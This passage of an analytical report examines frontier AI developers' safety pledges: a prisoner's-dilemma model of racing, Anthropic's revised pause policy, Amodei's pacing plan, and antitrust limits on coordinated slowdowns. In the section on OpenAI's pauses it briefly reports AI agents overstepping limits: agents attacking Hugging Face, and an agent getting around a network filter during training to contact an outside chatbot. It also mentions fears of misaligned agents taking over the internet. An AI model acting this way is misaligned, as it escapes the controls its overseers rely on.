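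Some wording in AI companies' documents fits this explanation. Anthropic (2025) described how it was "meeting and working towards" its voluntary commitments, a phrase that covers any it had not yet met. Anthropic's current safety framework opens with recommendations for the whole industry, and no company can break a recommendation. The signatories of the White House accord only "aim to" have their boards review compliance by January, and those of the Paris Call support outside evaluation "where appropriate".

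Other changes have strengthened companies' commitments. Anthropic's framework now sets a timetable for Risk Reports and has a section on outside review. The latest version of Google DeepMind's framework sets firmer conditions for further development. xAI publishes numerical limits that outsiders could test.

The timing does not show whether fear of lawsuits was the main reason Anthropic replaced its original pause commitment. The change came in February 2026, months before the FTC opened its inquiry but a month after California's Senate Bill 53 began requiring large developers to follow their published frameworks. Lawyers' advice is confidential, so outsiders have to judge from the texts. If fear of lawsuits were the main reason, Anthropic would also have had reason to hedge its promises about reporting, since a missed report is easy to prove. Instead, it made those promises more specific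 and loosened the one that could delay its models. That better fits the reason it gave, which was competition from less careful rivals.

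## How competition weakens voluntary promises

Anthropic said it loosened its pause commitment because less careful rivals would carry on if it paused. A company can want the whole industry to be careful and still expect to lose by being careful alone. An example with invented numbers shows when this happens and what would change it.

### Two companies and two choices

Suppose companies A and B are each preparing to train a more powerful model. Each can hold back until it has finished its safety work, or race by starting at once, and neither knows what the other will choose. Each company's payoff is a number that stands for everything it cares about, including profit, reputation and avoiding a disaster. If both hold back, each gets 8. If both race, each gets 4, because they share the market and run more risk. If only one races, it gets 10 and the other gets 1.

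If company B holds back, company A gets 8 by holding back and 10 by racing. If B races, A gets 1 by holding back and 4 by racing. A does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both therefore race and get 4, although each would get 8 if both held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Promising to hold back does not solve it if either company can break the promise without penalty.

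A penalty for racing changes the payoffs. It could be a fine, a lost contract or the departure of staff who joined because of the company's safety record.

| A's choice | A's payoff if B holds back | A's payoff if B races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 8 | 1 |
| Race, no penalty | 10 | 4 |
| Race, expected penalty of 2.5 | 7.5 | 1.5 |
| Race, expected penalty of 4 | 6 | 0 |

If the expected penalty is below 2, racing is still better for A whatever B does. Between 2 and 3, A does best by making the same choice as B. Both companies holding back and both racing are then stable outcomes, because neither company gains by changing course alone. Which one they reach depends on how much each trusts the other to hold back. With a penalty of 2.5, A should hold back only if it thinks B is more than 50% likely to do so. With a penalty of 2.2, it has to be more than 80% sure. Above 3, holding back is better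 even if B races.

The expected penalty for a breach is the size of the penalty multiplied by the chance of detection. If the penalty is 10, the chance of detection must exceed 30% before holding back is always the better choice. If the penalty is 5, the chance must exceed 60%, and if it is 3 or less, even certain detection is not enough. Embedded evaluators can raise the chance of detection, but they depend on courts, customers or regulators to impose a large enough penalty.

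Rivals also compete repeatedly, so if A races now, B can respond by racing in every later round. A then gets 10 once and 4 in each round after that, instead of 8 every round. With these numbers, the threat of retaliation alone is enough to keep A from racing if the chance of another round is at least one in three. AI developers release models every few months, so they might be able to restrain each other this way. The threat won't deter A, however, if A believes that one win will settle the contest, for example because the first company to automate AI research will stay ahead for good.

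People disagree about the payoffs. Someone who thinks disaster is likely if both companies race would value that outcome well below 4. If it were worth 0, A would do better to hold back when B raced, because holding back alone is worth 1. Much of the argument about whether one company should stop alone is about the payoff when both race.

### Six companies

Finnemore and Sikkink's finding that norms rarely reach a tipping point before a third of states adopt them means little in a group this small. Two of the six companies that signed the White House accord, Anthropic and OpenAI, have already let in embedded evaluators, which is enough to reach a third. The states in that research also lost little by moving early. A country that gave women the vote in 1920 lost nothing to a neighbour that refused, but a developer that delays a model can lose customers to one that does not.

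The sociologist Mark Granovetter showed in 1978 how much a group's behavior can depend on one member. Suppose the first of six companies will hold back whatever the others do, the second will if one other does, the third if two others do, and so on up to the sixth. All six hold back. But if the second company waits for two others instead of one, it won't hold back, and neither will the four after it, so the first company is left alone. If each company will hold back only when all the others do, a single refusal is enough for the other five to go ahead too.

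The economist Mancur Olson was more hopeful about small groups in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). He argued that each member gets a large enough share of the benefit to make contributing worthwhile, and that the others notice if it stops. AI developers do watch each other closely, as the criticism of xAI over Grok 4 showed.

But Olson made an exception for competitors who want to restrain themselves in their own market. They need almost everyone to take part, because a company that stays out can take business from the others, and it can demand large concessions for joining. The exception applies to delaying a model, since one rival's refusal puts every company that does delay at a disadvantage, but companies lose little by keeping their safety frameworks when one rival publishes none. This helps explain why frameworks spread to twelve companies while the clauses on halting work became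 weaker.

### Promises that depend on rivals

In April 2025, OpenAI wrote into its safety framework that it may adjust its own requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

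A clause like this can deter racing. If B knows that A will follow, B can expect a payoff of 4 from racing instead of 10. But the clause also allows OpenAI to loosen its rules in response to the least careful developer in the world, even one that never promised anything, and OpenAI decides for itself whether the conditions are met.

Anthropic's change went further. Until February 2026, its pause commitment applied regardless of what its rivals did. Under the policy that took effect on 24 February, Anthropic no longer expects to pause unless it has a significant lead. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* that one-sided commitments made little sense while competitors pushed ahead. Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. It also cited the ambiguity of its tests, a political climate that had turned against regulation,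 and security requirements for future models that no company could meet alone.

Chris Painter, METR's policy director, who had reviewed a draft of the new policy, told *Time* that the change was understandable but a bad sign for the world's readiness. He feared that without fixed thresholds, the danger could rise gradually without ever setting off an alarm. The condition about a lead is also hard to satisfy, since by Amodei's own account the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic already had rivals when it made the promise in 2023, and it had described the promise as a way of influencing them. But by 2026 its models were much closer to the thresholds, and keeping the promise required a greater sacrifice.

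In the following months, Anthropic acted more cautiously than its policy required. According to *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post by Tech Trenches, Amodei wrote on X in October that Anthropic had held back its Mythos model from February to June and probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". The company gave up its promise to pause just as it was delaying a valuable product. Such restraint can protect the public, but it influences rivals less than a promise would, because they learn about it too late for it to affect their own decisions.

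### Drift without a decision

In the two-company example, A decides to race, but a safety practice can also weaken without anyone choosing to break it. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) applies an idea from sociologist Diane Vaughan's study of the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart in 1986, killing its crew of seven. Engineers had documented erosion of the rubber seals in the shuttle's boosters for years, but because every flight came back safely, managers gradually accepted it as normal. The launch had already been delayed several times, and by the night before the disaster, engineers who wanted to wait had to prove that the launch was unsafe.

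When its direct competitor Airbus announced a new version of the A320, Boeing modified its old 737 into the 737 MAX because that was faster and cheaper than designing a new aircraft. Boeing added software to compensate for the larger engines, then gave the software more control over the aircraft while letting it rely on a single sensor. Boeing employees did much of the certification work for the American regulator. Two of the aircraft later crashed, in 2018 and 2019.

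Barkett and colleagues see the same pressure in AI. Each model that a company releases without catastrophe makes it harder to argue for stricter standards on the next. Because they chose three famous disasters, their study shows how drift happens but not how often it ends badly, and their evidence on AI is mainly public resignations and one serious incident. Still, their point about the burden of proof fits Anthropic's change of policy. Anthropic once had to pause if it could not show its safeguards were adequate. Now it explains its reasoning in a report and may continue. This change determines whether the company must pause when tests are ambiguous, as its biological tests were.

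### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI's conduct in 2026 is the best evidence that a company will sometimes slow down alone. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, it paused one kind of training for its latest models for two weeks, as Axios reported in August, and kept its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold until 28 August. On 20 September an agent got around a network filter during training and sent queries to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run, then paused all other tool-based training, testing and use of its most capable models. A week later Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that the company had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

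OpenAI did not make any of this depend on what its rivals did, and they kept releasing models. According to Tech Trenches, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September and two more models on 9 November. So for some weeks OpenAI acted alone in holding back.

But each of these decisions followed OpenAI's own accidents or failed tests. By then the company faced investigations and public alarm, and racing had become much riskier for it than for a competitor with a cleaner record. TheWrap's *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI* reports that Altman had already told *Fortune* this would be "an ill-advised moment to go public". In the example's terms, the expected penalty had risen above 3. A model that breaks out of its test environment also endangers its developer, which gives the developer a selfish reason to fix it first. The pauses show that a company will stop for a danger it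 has already seen, but they are weaker evidence that it will stop for one it only predicts.

### "We Must Pace the Frontier"

Amodei asked for restraint of that second kind in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), an essay published on 12 September. He recalls that he saw little sense in the pause that some proposed in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. He changed his mind because AI was starting to speed up AI development and the Hugging Face attack showed what a group of misaligned agents could do. He feared that a similar group might be able to take over much of the internet within six to twelve months, though Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) objects that he did not explain how he reached this forecast.

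His plan has three steps, and each depends on more people than the one before:

1. Every frontier developer admits embedded evaluators. Anthropic committed itself to this alone.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of development. Some forms of this are legally difficult and need government support.
3. Democratic governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify it.

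Anthropic acted alone in bringing in evaluators, the one step that doesn't slow development. A company that admits evaluators gives up some secrecy but can train its next model just as fast, and the evaluators make its later promises checkable. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei argued that companies should set standards together without waiting for legislation, and that this would go better if permanent evaluators could verify what each company did. He was trying to make broken promises more likely to be detected before asking anyone to hold back.

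#### How rivals replied

Altman, Hassabis and Musk all posted their agreement within hours. Musk's post read "Dario is right". Neither his statement nor Altman's fully endorsed the plan, according to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*. Altman accepted the need for pacing without saying how much OpenAI would slow down. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, Musk later added that research was unlikely to slow, although companies could keep new capabilities from the public. Withholding a finished model would not have prevented the summer's incidents, which happened inside the companies before any release, and it would not slow the use of AI to build better AI.

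Companies can easily agree that everyone should slow down as long as none of them has to go first. In June 2026 Anthropic offered to slow down if every rival did the same. Tech Trenches called this "a pledge that never has to be kept", since one rival would always refuse. That is a little harsh, because a conditional offer can assure rivals that they would not slow down alone, which is the trust they lack when the expected penalty lies between 2 and 3. But the starting point matters, and OpenAI's 2025 clause keeps its safeguards in force until a rival breaks ranks, whereas under Anthropic's June offer every company would keep racing until the last one agreed.

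The offer also attracted suspicion because of who made it. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts Amodei's claim that commercial competition encourages a race to the bottom, but notes that Anthropic was winning the race at the time and preparing to sell shares. A leader loses less than its pursuers if everyone slows down. Il Foglio similarly argues that a limit Anthropic imposes on itself becomes a competitive advantage once the state extends it to others. A cynical company could therefore write the same essay as a sincere one, so the proposal is poor evidence of motive, and actions a company takes at its own expense are better evidence.

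### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, for its next generation by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. He said no incident had prompted the delay, which is the main difference from OpenAI's pauses. The company also moved more than 100 technical employees from developing frontier models to projects such as alignment, according to Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*.

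Six weeks is a large part of a lead that rarely exceeds a few months. If Anthropic were three months ahead of its nearest rival, it would give up almost half its lead.

Tech Trenches doubts that outsiders can confirm the training delay, because they never saw the original November date. It still believes the date did move, because Anthropic had told investors in October that it would postpone the training by more than a month, and a false statement to them would carry legal risk. METR's team inside the company might be able to check the January date, but Anthropic alone decides when the safety work is good enough. Products also kept appearing on schedule. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% on the day the delay made headlines, although a stock-index change that forced some funds to buy may explain part of the rise.

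Under a second rule adopted at the same time, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research aimed at making later models more capable. Amodei wants Congress to require every frontier developer to wait 60 to 90 days, about four to six times as long. That gap is a rough measure of how far competition shortens a voluntary promise, though he calls the 14 days an experiment and may extend them.

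#### Can competition strengthen practices?

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that competition also pushes companies toward safety practices. When a candidate joins Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few such conversations, he writes, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. This is plausible because frontier developers compete for a small number of researchers, and losing them penalizes a company for racing. However, the evidence is his own recollection, and he doesn't name the practices.

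He concedes that the method works best for the company in the lead, and that staying in the lead speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026) presses this point in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, arguing that Anthropic leads its rivals into two races, one towards better safety practices and the other towards superintelligence. Mowshowitz considers this a bad trade because he thinks even Anthropic's practices are far from adequate. He also suspects that some job candidates praise a safety practice because they want to fit in at Anthropic, which could mislead employers who hear the praise.

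### Opposition from Meta and Nvidia

Amodei thought regulation would be the best way to pace development because it "covers even those who are unwilling to cooperate voluntarily", as quoted in The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*. Some of the unwilling companies had been working to prevent it.

In May 2026 President Trump cancelled the signing of an order on AI safety a few hours before the ceremony. The order would have invited developers to submit models to federal agencies up to 90 days before release. Musk, Zuckerberg and David Sacks had called him to warn that it could slow American AI, according to The Decoder's *Trump pulls AI safety order after last-minute calls*. Sacks feared that the voluntary system would gain standing and become mandatory in practice. Other companies wanted to cut the review to 14 days. The order Trump signed in June allowed up to 30 days.

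Zuckerberg, Musk and Nvidia's Jensen Huang then spoke separately to Trump against the industry-funded regulator Hassabis had proposed. They argued that it would give more power to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to the *Wall Street Journal* reporting in NDTV Profit's *Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang Convinced Trump Not To Set*. The administration did not pursue the plan. Musk lobbied against this joint arrangement in the same period that he endorsed Amodei's call for others.

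Huang said publicly that the industry could have both speed and safety and needed no new laws. Nvidia sells chips to AI developers, so a slowdown could reduce its sales. Zuckerberg wrote that every laboratory already has the "responsibility and incentive" to train its models at a safe pace, and pointed out that Meta had slowed work on its Muse model without asking its peers to do the same. In the example, this amounts to claiming that the expected penalty is already above 3. Meta's delay supports his claim for dangers that would hurt Meta, but it does not show that a company has enough reason to avoid harm that would fall mostly on other people.

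A few weeks later Zuckerberg helped to write the White House accord. He began thinking about it at a state dinner for China's president the week before the signing, according to a source in *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026). Other reports, collected in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026), credit him with drafting it. The accord does not limit the speed of development or create a regulator, so companies that had resisted a stronger arrangement could sign it. Microsoft and Amazon attended the ceremony but did not sign (Hindustan Times, *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*).

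### Rivals outside the agreement

An agreement among all American companies would still leave out Chinese ones. Amodei estimates that American models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). In September he had hoped that pacing would give "an extra year or two" before models reached critical capabilities. If Chinese developers kept up their speed, a delay that long would use up the whole American lead.

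Amodei therefore wants to slow Chinese developers by other means while American companies pace themselves. He supports limits on exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, better protection against theft of models, and action against unauthorised distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on the answers of a stronger one. If Chinese developers depend heavily on distillation, slower progress by American companies would slow them too, and the American lead would shrink by less than the full delay. Nobody outside the Chinese companies knows how much they depend on it.

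These measures make the third step of Amodei's plan harder. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times* called his proposal an attempt to curb China's AI development and preserve American dominance. Trump responded that "whoever wins with AI wins". The United States and China have since agreed to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. Neither government has offered to slow its companies down.

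Developers that publish their model weights, as DeepSeek in China does, put a different kind of pressure on promises. Once other people have copied the weights, the developer cannot withdraw the model, monitor its users or stop them from training its safeguards away. A company that restricts access to a dangerous capability protects the public only until someone publishes a model with the same capability. A delay of several months can still be useful, for instance if software makers use it to fix the flaws that a hacking model would find.

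An open release could also trigger clauses like OpenAI's. The developer of an open model cannot enforce safeguards on its users, so releasing the weights of a high-risk model would be the clearest case of a release without comparable protection. OpenAI could then relax its own requirements in response to a company that had signed none of the pledges.

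## Antitrust law, exclusion and who may write the rules

Two companies in a prisoner's dilemma would both gain from an enforceable agreement to hold back, but if they compete in the United States, that agreement may be illegal. Antitrust law limits what competitors may agree to, and a good motive is seldom a defence.

### Why agreements between rivals are suspect

Customers benefit when companies compete on price, quality and speed, and they lose that benefit when companies agree not to compete. Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 therefore bans contracts and conspiracies "in restraint of trade". Almost any contract restrains somebody, so the Supreme Court reads the ban as covering only unreasonable restraints. The Justice Department can prosecute the worst offenders, and customers can sue for three times their losses.

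Some agreements are illegal *per se*, meaning a court will not consider evidence that they did any good. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, a law firm's guide, puts price fixing, bid rigging, dividing up markets and restricting output in this category. Judges assess most other cooperation under the "rule of reason". The plaintiff must first show that the agreement harmed competition. The companies can answer that it also helped competition, for instance by creating a product that none of them could have made alone. The plaintiff can still win by showing that a less restrictive agreement would have achieved the same benefit.

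Two bakeries break antitrust law if they agree to bake fewer loaves, even if they think their town eats too much bread, but they probably do not break it by sharing the cost of an oven while still competing over what they bake in it.

### The engineers who banned bidding

The leading antitrust case on whether safety can justify limiting competition involved the National Society of Professional Engineers. Its code of ethics forbade members to discuss fees until a client had chosen an engineer, so clients could not compare prices. When the Justice Department sued, the society argued that engineers who had to underbid one another would skimp on their designs and endanger the public. The Supreme Court ruled against the society in 1978.

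The Court held that the society's defence assumed competition itself was harmful, and that the rule of reason does not allow this argument because Congress had already chosen competition. It did not decide whether cheap engineering was dangerous. An industry that wants different treatment has to ask Congress for an exemption. In 1990 the Court was just as strict with lawyers in Washington, D.C., who had jointly refused new cases for poor defendants until the city raised their fees. It ruled the boycott illegal per se, although higher fees might have improved the defence of poor people.

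AI developers who agreed to slow down because competition was making them careless would be relying on the engineers' argument. No court appears to have applied the precedent to a danger as large as the one these companies describe. A judge who believed in that danger might look for a way around the precedent, but a cautious lawyer would not count on it.

### Four kinds of joint conduct

Sharing threat information is the safest way for rivals to cooperate. In 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC, the two federal antitrust agencies, said that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to cause problems. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* explains that the statement covers technical details, such as the signature of an attack, and excludes information about prices, output, customers or strategy. A warning about a prompt that defeats several companies'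 safeguards is a close equivalent. But when OpenAI, Google and Anthropic reportedly joined forces in April 2026 against Chinese copying of their models, the acting head of the department's antitrust division would not discuss the case but said it was something his staff monitored, according to Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026).

Shared tests carry more antitrust risk. Courts would probably apply the rule of reason to companies that agree on how to measure whether a model helps someone build a weapon but decide separately how to respond to the result. A federal law also limits damages for research ventures and standards bodies that notify the government, though Holland & Knight considers this protection only partial.

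The danger is using a test to exclude a competitor. In 1980 steel companies opposed a proposal to allow plastic electrical conduit under a widely used American fire code. They recruited 230 people to join the association that wrote the code and vote against the proposal, which lost by four votes. The Supreme Court held in 1988 that this conduct was not immune from antitrust law. AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel* raises the same worry about frontier models, since a company that helps set a safety threshold influences when a competitor's model can pass it.

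With shared release conditions, companies agree that none of them will release a model with a certain capability until it passes certain checks. The agreement affects when products reach customers, and developers compete on release timing. The companies could argue that the conditions benefit competition because buyers would trust AI more and use more of it. Their antitrust risk would be lower if a standards body published the conditions and each company remained free to ignore them.

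An agreement to slow AI development carries the most antitrust risk. Holland & Knight's guide says a court could treat limits on computing power, on training runs or on the use of AI to improve AI as restrictions on output. It contrasts a promise to "collectively slow capability development" with one to invest jointly in safety research while each company sets its own timetable. The Justice Department has treated an agreement to slow innovation as an antitrust offence before. In 1969 it accused the big carmakers of conspiring to delay pollution controls, and they settled without admitting it.

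European law also covers such agreements. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for agreeing with Daimler to limit how well their diesel cars cleaned exhaust gas, although the companies had not fixed prices. The European Union's treaty allows restrictive agreements that promote technical progress and give consumers a fair share of the benefit, if they restrict no more than necessary and leave real competition. A safety agreement might fit that exception, but the companies would have to prove that it does.

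The features that make a safety pledge reliable also increase its antitrust risk. Pledges hold better when companies set the same limits, monitor one another and punish anyone who breaks them, but illegal cartels depend on the same three things.

### A lawsuit built from public statements

On 18 September 2026, six days after Dario Amodei's essay on pacing, four paying AI subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, which makes Grok. They allege that the companies conspired to slow improvements to competing products. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the complaint contains no internal documents. The complaint treats the essay as an offer, the other executives' replies as acceptance, and Amodei's request for an antitrust waiver as evidence that the companies knew the risk.

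According to The Korea Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026), the plaintiffs object that the companies replaced individual responsibility with collective restraint. They do not object to a company slowing down alone.

The case looks weak on the facts made public so far. Altman did not promise any particular slowdown, and Anthropic released a new model four days after the suit. The complaint also cites the July letter from AI employees, but American law generally protects competitors who petition the government together. Even so, the suit gives companies a reason to stay silent, because plaintiffs may quote in court an executive who publicly asks whether cooperation is legal.

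### Who wants an exemption

Amodei wrote that the government would "need to issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", as quoted in The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. Three days later Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, said the company had been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks and that they needed no waiver. The two statements do not quite conflict because, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety As Industry Faces Pressure*, the talks appeared to concern cooperation on safety, while Amodei also wanted limits on the speed of development.

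By 7 October, AI companies had asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown, according to *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026). Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff have proposed a much narrower exemption for sharing information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese theft of data. Such information sharing is the conduct that already carries the least antitrust risk.

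Current and former enforcers from both parties doubt that companies need an exemption. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson, giving his personal opinion, said that a company seeking both regulation and an antitrust exemption was asking for protection from new rivals. Lina Khan, FTC chair under President Biden, sees no need for special treatment. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Justice Department's antitrust division under Biden, thinks that real safety work is already legal. Stanley Woodward, the division's current head, was considering an update to the 2014 guidance and offered to meet any laboratory with a concern. As of 17 September no company had asked for a meeting, according to Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*.

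In November the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, published antitrust experts' views on the question in *AI & Antitrust* (2026). Most opposed an exemption but wanted guidance from the agencies. One thought the engineers' case might prevent courts from weighing safety against lost competition at all. Another opposed an exemption, arguing that the developers had shown they lacked the right incentives, and wanted regulation before release. The Chamber did not name the experts or say how many there were, so the survey is useful for learning the arguments but not for judging how common each view is.

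The experts' wish for guidance is reasonable, because companies have less of it than they used to. In December 2024 the agencies withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors. In February 2026 they began work on a replacement, which they had not issued by July, according to AI Central. The old guidelines offered a "safety zone" to collaborations with no more than 20% of a market, a share the leading AI developers would probably exceed together.

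### Business review letters

A company can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter before it acts. The company describes the proposed conduct in writing and supplies supporting documents. The antitrust division says whether it currently intends to challenge the plan, and publishes its reply. The FTC gives similar advisory opinions. In 2014 the department used a letter to clear a platform on which companies would share information about cyberattacks.

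Frontier developers could ask about a joint test programme in the same way. They would describe which results they planned to exchange, how they would keep product plans out of the discussion, and how other developers could join. The department could approve this programme without approving a slowdown.

The letter covers only the conduct the company described, and it reflects only the department's present intentions, which can change. In 2015 the department told IEEE, an engineers' association that writes technical standards, that it would not challenge a new patent policy. In 2020, under another administration, it withdrew much of this support in a second letter. A letter also does not stop state attorneys general or customers from suing, although a judge may find it persuasive. Only Congress can give companies firm protection from suits like the one filed in September.

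Letters are probably enough for information sharing and common tests, but an agreed slowdown would need an exemption, and enforcers are least willing to support one for that purpose. Hanley and Rao (2026) call the companies' request "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

### Can small developers afford the rules?

Ferguson's suspicion rests on an old argument about regulation. Many safety costs are fixed, so a large company can spread them over billions of dollars in sales while a small one cannot. If a safety framework, its tests and its reports require ten specialists at $400,000 each, the $4 million total is less than 1% of revenue for a company that earns $500 million a year, but 20% for one that earns $20 million.

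There is evidence that this happens. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg found in *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023) that websites used 15% fewer outside technology suppliers for European visitors in the week after the European Union began enforcing its data protection regulation in 2018. Websites were more likely to drop small suppliers, which made the market 17% more concentrated. Most of the effect had disappeared by the end of the year, but it lasted among advertising suppliers, which regulators watched most closely.

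Supporters of AI rules reply that a threshold can exempt small companies, and the main laws have one. California's Senate Bill 53 reserves its heaviest duties for developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and earn more than $500 million a year. The European Union presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations.

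A rough calculation shows which companies these compute thresholds exclude. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second. If it achieves 40% of that, 10²⁶ operations take about 70 million chip-hours, which cost about $140 million at a rental price of $2 an hour. Training at the European threshold costs a tenth as much, about $14 million. A company that can pay $140 million for one training run can also pay ten specialists. Paying them might strain a European start-up that spends $14 million, and falling prices will bring more companies above the threshold each year unless officials raise it. California's revenue condition avoids this problem.

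So the charge is weak against current American statutes, but it is stronger against the standards companies are planning for themselves, for three reasons.

- Hassabis's proposal, and perhaps the planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI, would select models by capability, so a small company with an efficient method could qualify. In December 2024 the Chinese developer DeepSeek reported that the final training run of its V3 model had cost only $5.6 million, excluding earlier research. A threshold based on computing power would have missed that model.
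- Buyers can extend a standard to companies that the law exempts. No statute requires software suppliers to obtain a SOC 2 report, an accountant's review of their security controls, but many business customers refuse to buy without one. If hospitals and banks begin to ask for a frontier safety certificate, a small developer will need it too.
- Some duties are impossible for developers that publish their model weights, whatever their budget. A rule that safeguards must survive deliberate tampering would in practice ban open release of any model it covered.

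The disagreement about open weights is mainly about how dangerous the models are. People who think a capable open model could help kill thousands of people will see its exclusion as the purpose of the rule, while those who doubt this will see a leading company removing a cheaper rival. Independent evidence about what these models can do would help more than further argument about companies' motives.

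Aidan Gomez of Cohere opposes any antitrust waiver for the leading laboratories. His company competes with them for business customers, so he has an interest in the question, as they do. Ferguson said in August that competition among model developers was "pretty ferocious" and that the cost of building a competitive model seemed to be falling, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* (2026). If he is right, new companies can still enter the market, so a badly designed rule would do more damage now than in a market that nobody could enter.

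### Who authorised the companies?

In the engineers' case, the Court left it to Congress to decide when competition is too dangerous. Critics of company-made safety rules make a similar point about democracy. They argue that a company writing a safety framework decides how much risk of catastrophe other people must accept, though those people did not choose the company.

*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* judges six arrangements on six criteria and rates the legitimacy of laboratories' voluntary commitments as "failing". The commitments fail four criteria, the worst result of any arrangement. The companies define the risks, choose the tests and interpret the results. When Anthropic revised its policy in May 2025, no outside body could demand a justification or impose a penalty.

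The comparison also shows that a statute does not fully answer the objection. An elected parliament approved the European Union's AI Act, yet the paper rates the Act's legitimacy as only "strained", partly because private standards bodies turn its general requirements into technical specifications. The paper rates American regulation of medical AI devices higher, as "adequate", because manufacturers have to prove safety with evidence that qualified outsiders can review.

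These ratings come from one analyst, who asks others to repeat the exercise. Under the paper's test, an arrangement is legitimate if it gives public reasons that the people affected could reasonably accept. But the paper bases the "failing" grade mostly on the lack of democratic authorisation, which is a different matter. Companies that publish Risk Reports do give reasons, so a second analyst could justify a slightly higher grade. The paper's claim that nobody outside the companies checks their reports has also been too strong since METR's team started work at Anthropic.

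The objection has less force against a company that binds only itself, because nobody needs a mandate to be more careful than the law requires. It is stronger when the rule affects competitors and customers who had no say, or when officials accept it in place of a law. On 3 December 2026 the Justice Department published a nine-page memo on how companies should handle AI. *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the memo cites the White House Accord and calls for rigorous internal controls. An elected president endorsed the Accord, but Mark Zuckerberg reportedly drafted it and no legislature voted on it. Prosecutors may now use the Accord as a guide to responsible conduct.

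### What wider participation has changed

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is the largest attempt to involve more people in writing the rules. Independent experts led the drafting in 2024 and 2025, and nearly a thousand companies, academics and civil-society groups could comment. Critics cited in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* complained that industry still had better access. Model developers, for example, had their own workshops with the experts.

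Participation affected the text. The third draft made it optional for developers to assess risks such as large-scale discrimination, and civil-society groups protested. Under the final code, developers are to consider fundamental rights when they look for systemic risks. But the code lists only four risks they must always assess: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. These resemble the dangers the companies' own frameworks already covered.

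Smaller countries have had more influence on testing than on rules. In 2025, government institutes from several countries, including Singapore and Kenya, published a joint test of two open-weight models in ten languages, among them Malay and Kiswahili. The models' safeguards were generally somewhat weaker in languages other than English. A developer that tests only in English would miss this, and American and British institutes had little reason to look for it first. The wider network of institutes has since weakened because the United States withdrew from its commitments to joint testing.

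In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts and a regular dialogue on AI open to every member state. Both give countries without frontier developers a place in the discussion, but neither can write rules for companies.

Participants have had more influence when they controlled something a company needed. Cambridge, Massachusetts, won the right to inspect Biogen because the company needed the city's permission. The European code matters to developers because a regulator backs it. The four civil-society groups that signed the Paris Call can criticise a company that ignores it, but they cannot deny that company a permit.

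## What happens when legislators take a practice up

A legislature can require every large developer to have a safety framework, including developers that would never sign a pledge. California, New York and Illinois have each passed such a law since 2025. Under these laws a company must publish its framework and follow it, but the company still decides most of what the framework contains.

### From company policy to statute

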